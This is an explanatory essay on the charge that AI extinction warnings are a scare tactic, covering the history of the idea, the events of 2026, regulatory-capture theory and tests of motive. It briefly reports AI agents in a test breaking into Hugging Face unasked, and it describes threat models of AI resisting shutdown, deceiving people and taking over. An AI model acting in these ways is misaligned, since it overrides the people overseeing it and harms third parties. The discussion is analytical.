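# Is the fear of AI a scare tactic? The charge, the replies and the evidence

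## What the warnings say and how the dispute arose

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about it since the 1950s, mostly for each other. It reached a wider public around 2014 and governments in 2023. In September 2026 it became front-page news, when staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models said openly that their work might kill everyone. (Such companies go by the name of frontier developers; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known.)

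The warnings have always had sceptics, who think existential risk from AI is negligible or greatly overstated. Many of them are also harsh critics of the AI industry. Some go further and make the scare-tactic charge that people spread warnings of AI catastrophe for gain, whether in sales, regulation, money or votes, and not because the danger is real.

### The warning in four steps

The argument behind the warning comes in many versions, but nearly all of them pass through the same four steps:

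1. Developers build an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The usual word for this is superintelligence, and it remains hypothetical.
2. The system acquires aims its makers did not intend. Developers do not write a modern AI's aims into it line by line. They train it, rewarding some outputs over others, and what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they wanted. Alignment is the work of making the two match.
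3. People can no longer correct the system or stop it. Researchers call this loss of control.
4. The loss is permanent, so no later generation gets to repair the mistake.

An AI would not have to hate anyone to do what the warnings describe. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal repeats the stock example of an AI that is given the job of making paperclips and turns the whole universe into paperclips, people included, though it has nothing "against" the material it uses.

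A person can doubt any of the four steps, and the chance of catastrophe is found by multiplying their probabilities. Someone who thinks each step is 56% likely, given the steps before it, ends up at about a 10% chance of catastrophe. At 30% per step, the chance drops below 1%. People in AI circles call this figure their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster. There are no past superintelligences whose failures could be counted, so a p(doom) is a judgement, and two informed people can differ tenfold without either making an arithmetic mistake.

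Misuse is a different danger, in which the system does what its user asks and the user wants to do harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguished the two dangers in a January 2026 essay. Semafor summarised his concerns as AI itself seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals using it to make bioweapons. Either misuse or a loss of control could kill everyone. The blogger behind Noahpinion imagines a nihilistic teenager using a superintelligent AI to order a world-ending virus from a gray-market laboratory, which would be misuse. The blogger adds that a swarm of rogue AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code terminal) could do the same thing unasked, which would be a loss of control.

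An essayist in the British magazine Prospect, who rejects the extinction story, lists many harms AI already does: machine-made slop, stolen intellectual property, data centres that use a lot of energy, the hidden human labour behind the data, lost jobs, and above all the power that an infatuated society hands to one industry. The writer also wants regulation, and grants that malicious users could disrupt essential internet services or perhaps get help with a bioweapon, though the latter might be hard in practice. This critic disagrees with those who warn of extinction only over the four steps. Critics of this kind make the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the damage AI is doing now. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says that if we build the rules around a fantasy of the future, "we lose sight of where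 the real power lies".

### From Turing to the accusations of 2023

The idea behind the warnings appeared first in fiction. The Prospect essayist traces it through *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity, and suggests that these stories have primed the public to believe the industry's claims. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as Butler had imagined.

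Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, raised the worry about aims in *Science* in 1960. He warned that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program, replied in the same journal that year that machines have no will of their own and do what people have instructed them to do. The exchange is still a fairly good model of how to disagree, because Samuel disputed Wiener's argument without attributing the error to Wiener's interests.

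In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime colleague of Turing's, added the mechanism that most current warnings rely on. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

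The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of its argument rests on two claims. The first is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a system kind. The second is that almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off, because both help it achieve that goal. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were voicing similar fears at about the same time, and their fame brought the subject to people outside universities.

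They also drew the first well-known public mockery. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours rapid technical change, gives a yearly "Luddite Award" to people it considers obstacles to innovation. Its award for 2015 went to "alarmists" who talked of an AI apocalypse. Calling someone a Luddite accuses them of an unreasonable fear that holds back useful machines, which is not yet the scare-tactic charge. Hawking and Bostrom had no AI to sell, so it would have sounded odd to claim that they were trying to attract customers.

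In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. That May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building and selling the technology they warned about.

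The warning had hardly changed since the Luddite Award, but the people giving it now included sellers of AI, which made their motives an obvious question. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to bring about rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its leading firms.

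By then the belief was common among researchers with no company to promote. Noahpinion cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), which had thousands of respondents. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5–10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the average was between 15% and 20%. The survey is evidence against the idea that a few executives made the fear up, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the fear is correct, because being an expert in building AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting its effects on the world.

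People who warn about AI do not defend everything that was said in 2023 and 2024. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei, in his January 2026 essay, dated the peak of AI "doomerism" to those years and complained that its language was often exaggerated and "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He also objected that discussion had since swung towards opportunity alone, when he thought the real danger was considerably closer than it had been in 2023.

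### September 2026

The events of September followed a tense summer. In July, OpenAI agents in a test broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, though no one had asked them to. That month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on his blog for a coordinated slowdown and for governments to step in, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, include Altman among the OpenAI leaders who spoke of a frightening new phase around that time.

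Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27, had trained as a mathematician, and had spent three years working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of teaching a language model, on vast quantities of text), mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said executives tone down their fears for the press and voice them in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the fears were a scare tactic.

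Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake, and said private companies should not be making this decision alone. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor but feared that it would. Coxon therefore has first-hand knowledge of what his colleagues believe and how they talk, but the rest of what he says is prediction.

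According to the same interview, Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and so gave them up. His defenders have relied on this detail more than any other. Economists would call it a costly signal, an action that is expensive for someone insincere and is therefore some evidence of sincerity. It is decent evidence here but not conclusive, because Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI and could profit if fear raises the value of AI companies.

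A reply from inside Anthropic probably turned the resignation into an international story. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Reports differ on whether he wrote this on the Tuesday or the Wednesday, which time zones may explain. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Marks said the work continues regardless because of commercial incentives and because developers believe they are racing against others less responsible than themselves.

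TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "I think the risk from present models is low," a sentence that many retellings left out. He fears superintelligence arising when AI improves AI, the mechanism Good described in 1965. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that current models carry no risk of extinction and could at worst hack into something and damage infrastructure. Showing that today's chatbots cannot exterminate anyone therefore refutes neither man, because the disagreement is over where the technology is going and how fast.

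Coxon's first post had over 115 million views within about a day, by Mills's count. Nobody seems sure why. Noahpinion lists people who had done much the same before him, including Hinton in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026. It guesses that the Hugging Face attack and an AI's reported solution of a famous mathematical problem had made people readier to listen. OpenAI announced the solution on the day Coxon quit. The Prospect essayist finds it strange that a junior researcher repeating old claims set off a panic, and blames a press that assumes the makers of a technology must know best.

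Amodei published his own essay on Saturday 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he gave two reasons. AI had since roughly that summer been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. And the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage; he thought one might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

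- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

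The pacing Amodei asked for would let training and technical progress continue but make companies take the time to align and safeguard their models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the relevant faults, and in his view an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. Readers may find this argument convenient for Anthropic, which reached the front of the field in the meantime, but they can check it against what the models do. Amodei also mentioned that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, so he knew how some readers would take this one.

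Altman answered the same day. His post, which The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026) prints in full, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man had endorsed the whole plan, since Altman accepted the principle and the evaluators and Musk named no policy. Anthropic is also a large customer of Musk's company, which sells it data-centre capacity, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

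President Donald Trump, who has dismissed the alarm as a hoax, refused a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", which is the capture accusation on a national scale. Alberto quotes that passage in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and found that readings of Amodei's essay ranged from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to a proposal that does not go nearly far enough. The listing is weaker grounds for suspicion than it may seem, because Hubinger's remark might complicate the offering, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*.

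The argument continued into November. On the 16th, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. On the 30th, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

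### Insincere, false, harmful

People who argue about these warnings tend to conflate three claims: that the people giving them are insincere, that the warnings are false, and that they do harm. The full scare-tactic charge asserts both insincerity and falsehood. But any of the three claims can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Some criticisms of the warnings allow that the people giving them are sincere but mistaken. The Prospect essayist accuses Silicon Valley of cultivating a myth about its own genius, but adds that the companies "now seem to believe this myth themselves". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in a *New York Times* column that Singal discusses, attributes the apocalyptic tone of some AI leaders to the rationalist movement, a subculture centred on Berkeley in which rapid AI progress is an article of faith. Noahpinion argues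 that a coordinated slowdown would cost the leading companies money, because upstarts could catch up, and that their call for one therefore shows real fear. A critic might answer that a slowdown on the leaders' terms could just as well protect them. Even if Noahpinion is right, the argument shows only that the leaders are sincere, which doesn't answer Newport's objection.

Conversely, a company preparing to sell shares could play up a danger for publicity, and the danger could still be real. This is why Singal objects to judging the warning by the people who give it, for instance by their odd lifestyles. It is also why he will not treat Jensen Huang as a neutral party on the other side. Huang heads Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI runs on, and has as much reason as anyone to want the public calm. Interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't show whether it is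 true.

A warning could do harm even if it were sincere and true, as Coxon's own account shows. He says the people at Anthropic understand the stakes, believe that nobody else will act responsibly, and conclude that they must build superintelligence first. If he is right, fear of superintelligence is helping to speed up its construction. Even a false warning might do good. The evaluators Amodei wants inside the AI companies could go years without finding any sign of superintelligence and still catch many ordinary security failures.

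## The claim that companies use fear to sell AI and shape regulation

Some critics argue that AI companies stand to gain from frightening people. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises it as immensely powerful. If governments respond with strict safety rules, large firms can pay for compliance more easily than small ones, so the warning can also keep out competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists distraction from present harms as another supposed motive and says that regulatory capture is the most popular story. He thinks all of these stories are clearly false.

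### Fear as advertising

Michael Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, responds in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* to Coxon's assurance that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for a trillion-dollar stock-market listing. To justify that value, they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and it is hard to think of anything more powerful than a technology that could wipe us out. Office customers can also infer that a system this powerful can probably handle everyday tasks such as email.

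Serazio also argues that the pitch has become more frenzied because AI is enormously expensive, its business model is still speculative, and investors will get their money back only if people let it into most of their working and private lives. He describes the anguish of Coxon and Amodei as part of the sale, "intentional or not". That qualification makes his argument hard to refute, because it could be true even if Coxon meant everything he wrote. It also makes the accusation weaker. If nobody intends the effect, nobody is spreading fear for gain, and Serazio is claiming only that honest alarm also helps sell AI.

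The effect on a company's valuation is easiest to see with some invented figures. Suppose a company would be worth $10 trillion if it built superintelligence and $200 billion if it didn't. An investor who gives superintelligence a 5% chance should value the company at $690 billion. If a frightened engineer persuades the investor that the chance is 10%, the value rises to $1.18 trillion. Suppose the investor then takes the warning literally and assumes that one superintelligence in ten kills everyone, shareholders included. The company is still worth $1.08 trillion. The danger takes little off the price, while the implied power adds a lot to it. (The sum leaves out anything the warning might cost the company, such as a law that delays its product.)

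Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the September appeals for a slowdown self-serving, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* He suggested that talk of danger was useful "hype & puffery" before a share sale. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, made a similar argument in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). He thinks the leading companies are promoting their caution as well as their power, presenting themselves as the safest bet so that investors and chip suppliers favour them over smaller rivals.

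A warning could also help with recruitment. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming and might kill everyone has a strong reason to work where they can influence the outcome. An essay from 4S, a society for the social study of science, cites more than twenty years of research on how excitement about an innovation attracts resources and new people and creates pressure to move faster. Coxon may be an example of such a recruit, since he considered Anthropic more cautious than OpenAI, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). But he soon resigned, so a company can evidently lose staff as well as attract them through a reputation for taking the danger seriously.

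Press coverage is probably the simplest part of the claim. Stories about AI ending the world help reporters attract readers and executives attract attention. A columnist in Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) admits that journalists exaggerate a little to attract readers, and says the exaggeration compounds when they interview executives who are promoting a company. Science and Culture Today adds that the drama also makes the technology press look more important.

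Critics of technology can take part in this without meaning to. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers and so repeats its sellers' claims. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell to investors. Meta wants investors to believe that it is uncannily good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls minds accepts that claim, which is the one that matters to advertisers, and objects only on moral grounds. A critic who accuses OpenAI of building a machine cleverer than all of humanity likewise accepts OpenAI's claims about its technology.

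Vinsel advises researchers to begin with harms that people already suffer. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that scholars who deplore the damage done by technology often go on to study some fashionable invention that hardly anyone uses yet. The advice is good for choosing a research topic. But repeating a seller's claims is a mistake only if the claims are exaggerated, so dismissing the extinction warning as criti-hype assumes that AI could not become powerful enough to overpower humanity. The two sides disagree about exactly that, so a sceptic has to win that argument before using the term.

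### Costly rules as protection

The claim about regulation has a longer history and a better theory behind it than the claim about sales. In 1976 the American economist Bruce Yandle joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics and to find businesses grateful for the help. Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that some industry representatives instead feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that firms often want protection from competition and technological change, and that a well-designed rule can provide it while the public believes the rule serves everyone.

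His example was the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut down their competitors one day a week. Large AI companies would gain from safety rules that are harder for smaller competitors to afford. If a rule cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

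Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* explained how to recognise such an alliance from the details of a rule. This is the most useful part of the theory for testing the charge. Bootleggers, for example, want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not on drinking it. Yandle's clues include stricter limits for newcomers than for existing firms, "grandfather clauses" that exempt whatever is already in place, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of setting a target. A 1977 American law, for instance, required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. The law delighted both producers of dirty coal and most environmental groups.

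Yandle also gives the example of the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the bird. Similar restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. The company benefited from the restrictions, but that doesn't imply that the owl was safe.

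Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the theory into the AI dispute with an essay in June 2023. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reported that he told a podcast he had written it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, illustrates the theory with national Prohibition instead of Sunday laws. In his account, the Baptists of AI are true believers. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI sellers, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter. He compares this with banking after 2008, when Congress passed a law meant to deal with banks "too big to fail" and the same banks grew much larger.

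Andreessen follows Yandle up to this point, and he grants that the Baptists might be right even if the bootleggers use them as cover. He then goes further and says that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers themselves, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to spread panic. One of his examples is a Stanford report. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay, followed the link and found that the researchers already worked at Stanford and were studying AI's possible benefits as well as its dangers. Andreessen's test, which dismisses people who make money from the views they express, would also disqualify epidemiologists who warn about epidemics and, applied evenly, venture capitalists who write in praise of AI.

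Andreessen has another explanation for why some AI builders warn about their own work. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." As in the advertising explanation, the warnings make the work seem more powerful, but the motive is vanity rather than money. Andreessen advises watching what such people do and ignoring what they say.

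The accusations of October 2023 concerned a specific policy, the licensing of AI. Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that two bad ideas were circulating: that AI could make us extinct, and that governments should therefore license it. Together, he said, they made a "massively, colossally dumb idea" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he also called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists" against open source. Licensing would worry open-source developers in particular because many have no legal department, and they could hardly promise a regulator to control the use of a published model when they can't recall it or see who is using it. Ng said he favoured "thoughtful regulation", so his position is quite different from Andreessen's.

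Yann LeCun made his accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in the same month. He was already thinking along these lines in February, when he called Vinsel's essay "excellent" (LeCun, 2023). LeCun had interests of his own, since he worked for Meta, which was then giving its models away, and he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, by Alexander's account.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. He repeated the charge in September 2026, after leaving that post. If Anthropic and OpenAI had dangerous unreleased models, he said, they should slow down and agree not to build superintelligence. Demanding the regulations they favoured in return, he said, would be "blackmail of the public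 and the political system". The challenge is fair, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, which is one reason Amodei had asked for the government's help.

Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests AI models submitted voluntarily by their developers, has a more concrete complaint. He told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency, and were instead promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for an evaluation lab, so he has a stake in who does the testing. If he is right, the companies are not seeking what Yandle described, because a firm that sets the terms of its own audit makes things easier for itself without making them harder for its rivals. The firm may also gain legal protection. The investor Gavin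 Baker expects outside evaluators to help limit the companies' future liability, and PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026) lists escape from legal blame among the rewards of alarm. In reply, Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

### Accusers who want opposite things

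People who make the commercial charge agree on the companies' motives but little else. Investors mostly make it because they fear regulation. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* quotes Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, complaining in September 2026 of "hyperbolic scare tactics, which I think are hiding behind a political agenda". Andreessen wants open markets, not regulation, to shape AI, according to a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast summary from his own firm.

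Left-wing critics of the industry make the charge because they think governments regulate too little. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) says the press's obsession with doomsday distracts from a deadlier problem, the collapse of the American agencies meant to protect the public. A writer for Salon describes talk of AI escaping control as "an accountability sink coupled with an investor pitch". An accountability sink is an arrangement in which blame disappears because nobody seems to have made the decision, as when no executive is at fault because the AI "broke out". The writer also quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who thinks the story of a machine god is meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, climate damage and bosses who use AI as an excuse to fire workers.

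The two camps also disagree about the product. Salon's writer regards language models as souped-up predictive text. Andreessen thinks AI is quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created, and promises every child an infinitely patient tutor. Vinsel's definition makes critics a source of hype when they repeat claims like these, so Andreessen can't really complain that other people exaggerate AI's power, and he objects instead to the conclusion they draw from it.

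The accusers also disagree about whether the alarm is sincere. In November Townhall's columnist compared Amodei to the showman P. T. Barnum, for claiming that AI threatens everyone and then implying that only he can save us. Two months earlier, Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) had approvingly quoted a technology executive who called the AI companies' belief in catastrophe a "doomsday cult". Calling the belief a cult implies that it is sincere, whereas comparing Amodei to Barnum implies that he is putting on a show. One company may well employ both showmen and believers, and Gebru's account of the industry allows for true believers, but a critic then needs to say which people are which.

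A person can accept the warning and still suspect the companies' motives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who advised Coxon before he resigned, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of slowing down was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address the danger. He accuses them of using fear to avoid serious rules, not to obtain rules as Sacks claims.

### What the charge predicts

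Both mechanisms would affect companies' behavior in ways anyone can look for. These predictions are useful only where they differ from what sincerely frightened executives would do, so the table includes that behavior too.

| | If fear is advertising | If fear is a route to protective rules | If executives are sincerely afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they warn | Around launches and share sales | While legislators are drafting rules | At awkward moments too, and before they had anything to sell |
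| What they say in private | Calmer things than in public | Much about rivals, little about extinction | Things at least as grave as in public |
| Which dangers they stress | Those that make the product sound powerful | Those they can pin on small or open-source rivals | Those they find in their own models |
| Which rules they support | Few that would slow sales | Rules with high fixed costs, or exemptions for existing firms | Rules that bind the largest developers, themselves included |
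| What they do with a dangerous model | Publicise it, hold it back briefly, then sell it | Sell it, and ask for limits on everyone else's | Hold it back even when rivals gain |

A call for regulation proves very little about motive by itself, since a frightened executive and a scheming one would both make it. As with Yandle's Sunday laws, the details matter, which for AI companies include their lobbying record and what happened to the models they called too dangerous to release.

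Alexander has applied the test of timing to Amodei. In October 2013 Amodei had a long recorded discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, about the danger that superintelligence could destroy humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei wasn't working in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. This is good evidence that he did not invent the fear, or the wish for coordination, to help with a share sale in 2026. It doesn't show that Anthropic has never exploited either, and it doesn't answer Serazio's version of the charge, because Serazio never said that the fear was fake.

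These mechanisms can also conflict with each other and harm the company. A company advertising its product wants customers to use it everywhere, but to win protective rules it has to persuade legislators that widespread use is dangerous. In August 2026 Baker said that Amodei's warnings had helped to fuel a backlash against the industry, particularly data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). He wanted Amodei to be a more positive advocate for his own business. Amodei denied that his message had been mostly negative and blamed the backlash on public distrust and the industry's failure so far to deliver its promised benefits. He also thought that equating regulation with regulatory capture was peculiar to Silicon Valley, and that many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

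Fear may also lead to rules that no AI company would want. CBN mentions an AI Kill Switch Act with supporters in both parties. Representative Ted Lieu explained that people must be able to turn off all AI models and agents, which would include Anthropic's. Executives who say publicly that their product might kill people also give future plaintiffs evidence that they knew of the danger. Frightened customers may switch to a competitor or stop using AI.

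The appeal to fear may also be wrong for its audience. *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018) reviews Yandle's theory and finds that which moral arguments win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A president who calls the AI danger a hoax and talks constantly about beating China is unlikely to be persuaded by warnings of extinction, so a company that wanted protection from him would do better to talk about China. The Associated Press suggests, however, that the companies were looking ahead to the midterm elections and a Congress that might be easier to persuade.

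## The claim that the alarm is a hoax or an organised campaign

President Trump is the most powerful person to reject the warnings. On Sunday 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he said at a golf tournament in Ireland that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. The next day he wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and climate change.

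RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes Trump's message to those involved: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" In another post, which the Hindustan Times reproduced, he promised that the public would soon find out "they're working for people" who do not have America's interests at heart, but he didn't say which people. Other details in the posts are also hard to check. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, points out that Trump said China's president had "just announced" that China would not stand in AI's way, without saying where. Trump also blamed American permitting rules for Google's plans in Finland without citing Google.

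Trump was a little more careful when he spoke aloud. That Monday he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a popular technology podcast. Over the speaker, Trump told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax", but added that "we have to be a little bit careful" and proceed prudently without stopping an industry, as CBN reported.

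Trump's administration had already treated some AI as dangerous. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The order is compatible with calling an AI takeover a hoax, because a government can fear what foreigners might do with a model without believing that the model will escape control. But it does mean that Trump was not calling all talk of AI danger a hoax.

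Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but if he is right about the effect of the rules, the executives are probably sincere, because they are asking for something that would hurt their own companies. Andreessen and Sacks, by contrast, accuse the same executives of wanting rules because the rules would protect them. A critic can hold either view of what regulation would do to these companies, but can't use both to show that the alarm is fake.

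### What the Speaker said the president meant

On Tuesday Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave reporters a milder version of the claim. He said people had "all seen this movie before", with a catastrophe, a media frenzy, and everybody saying we will be dead in ten years. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes his conclusion that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years. That's a hoax." Another writer at RedState similarly wrote that people who predict doom on any issue are generally wrong.

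A forecast is a hoax only if it is meant to deceive. Johnson kept Trump's word "hoax" but dropped most of the accusation. He also denied a claim that isn't in the best-known warnings. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is consistent with thinking survival much more likely than not. Even Coxon, who was gloomier, spoke of "a strong chance" of everyone dying soon if the pace did not slow. A person could agree with Johnson that we will probably all be here in 2036 and still regard a one-in-ten risk as an emergency.

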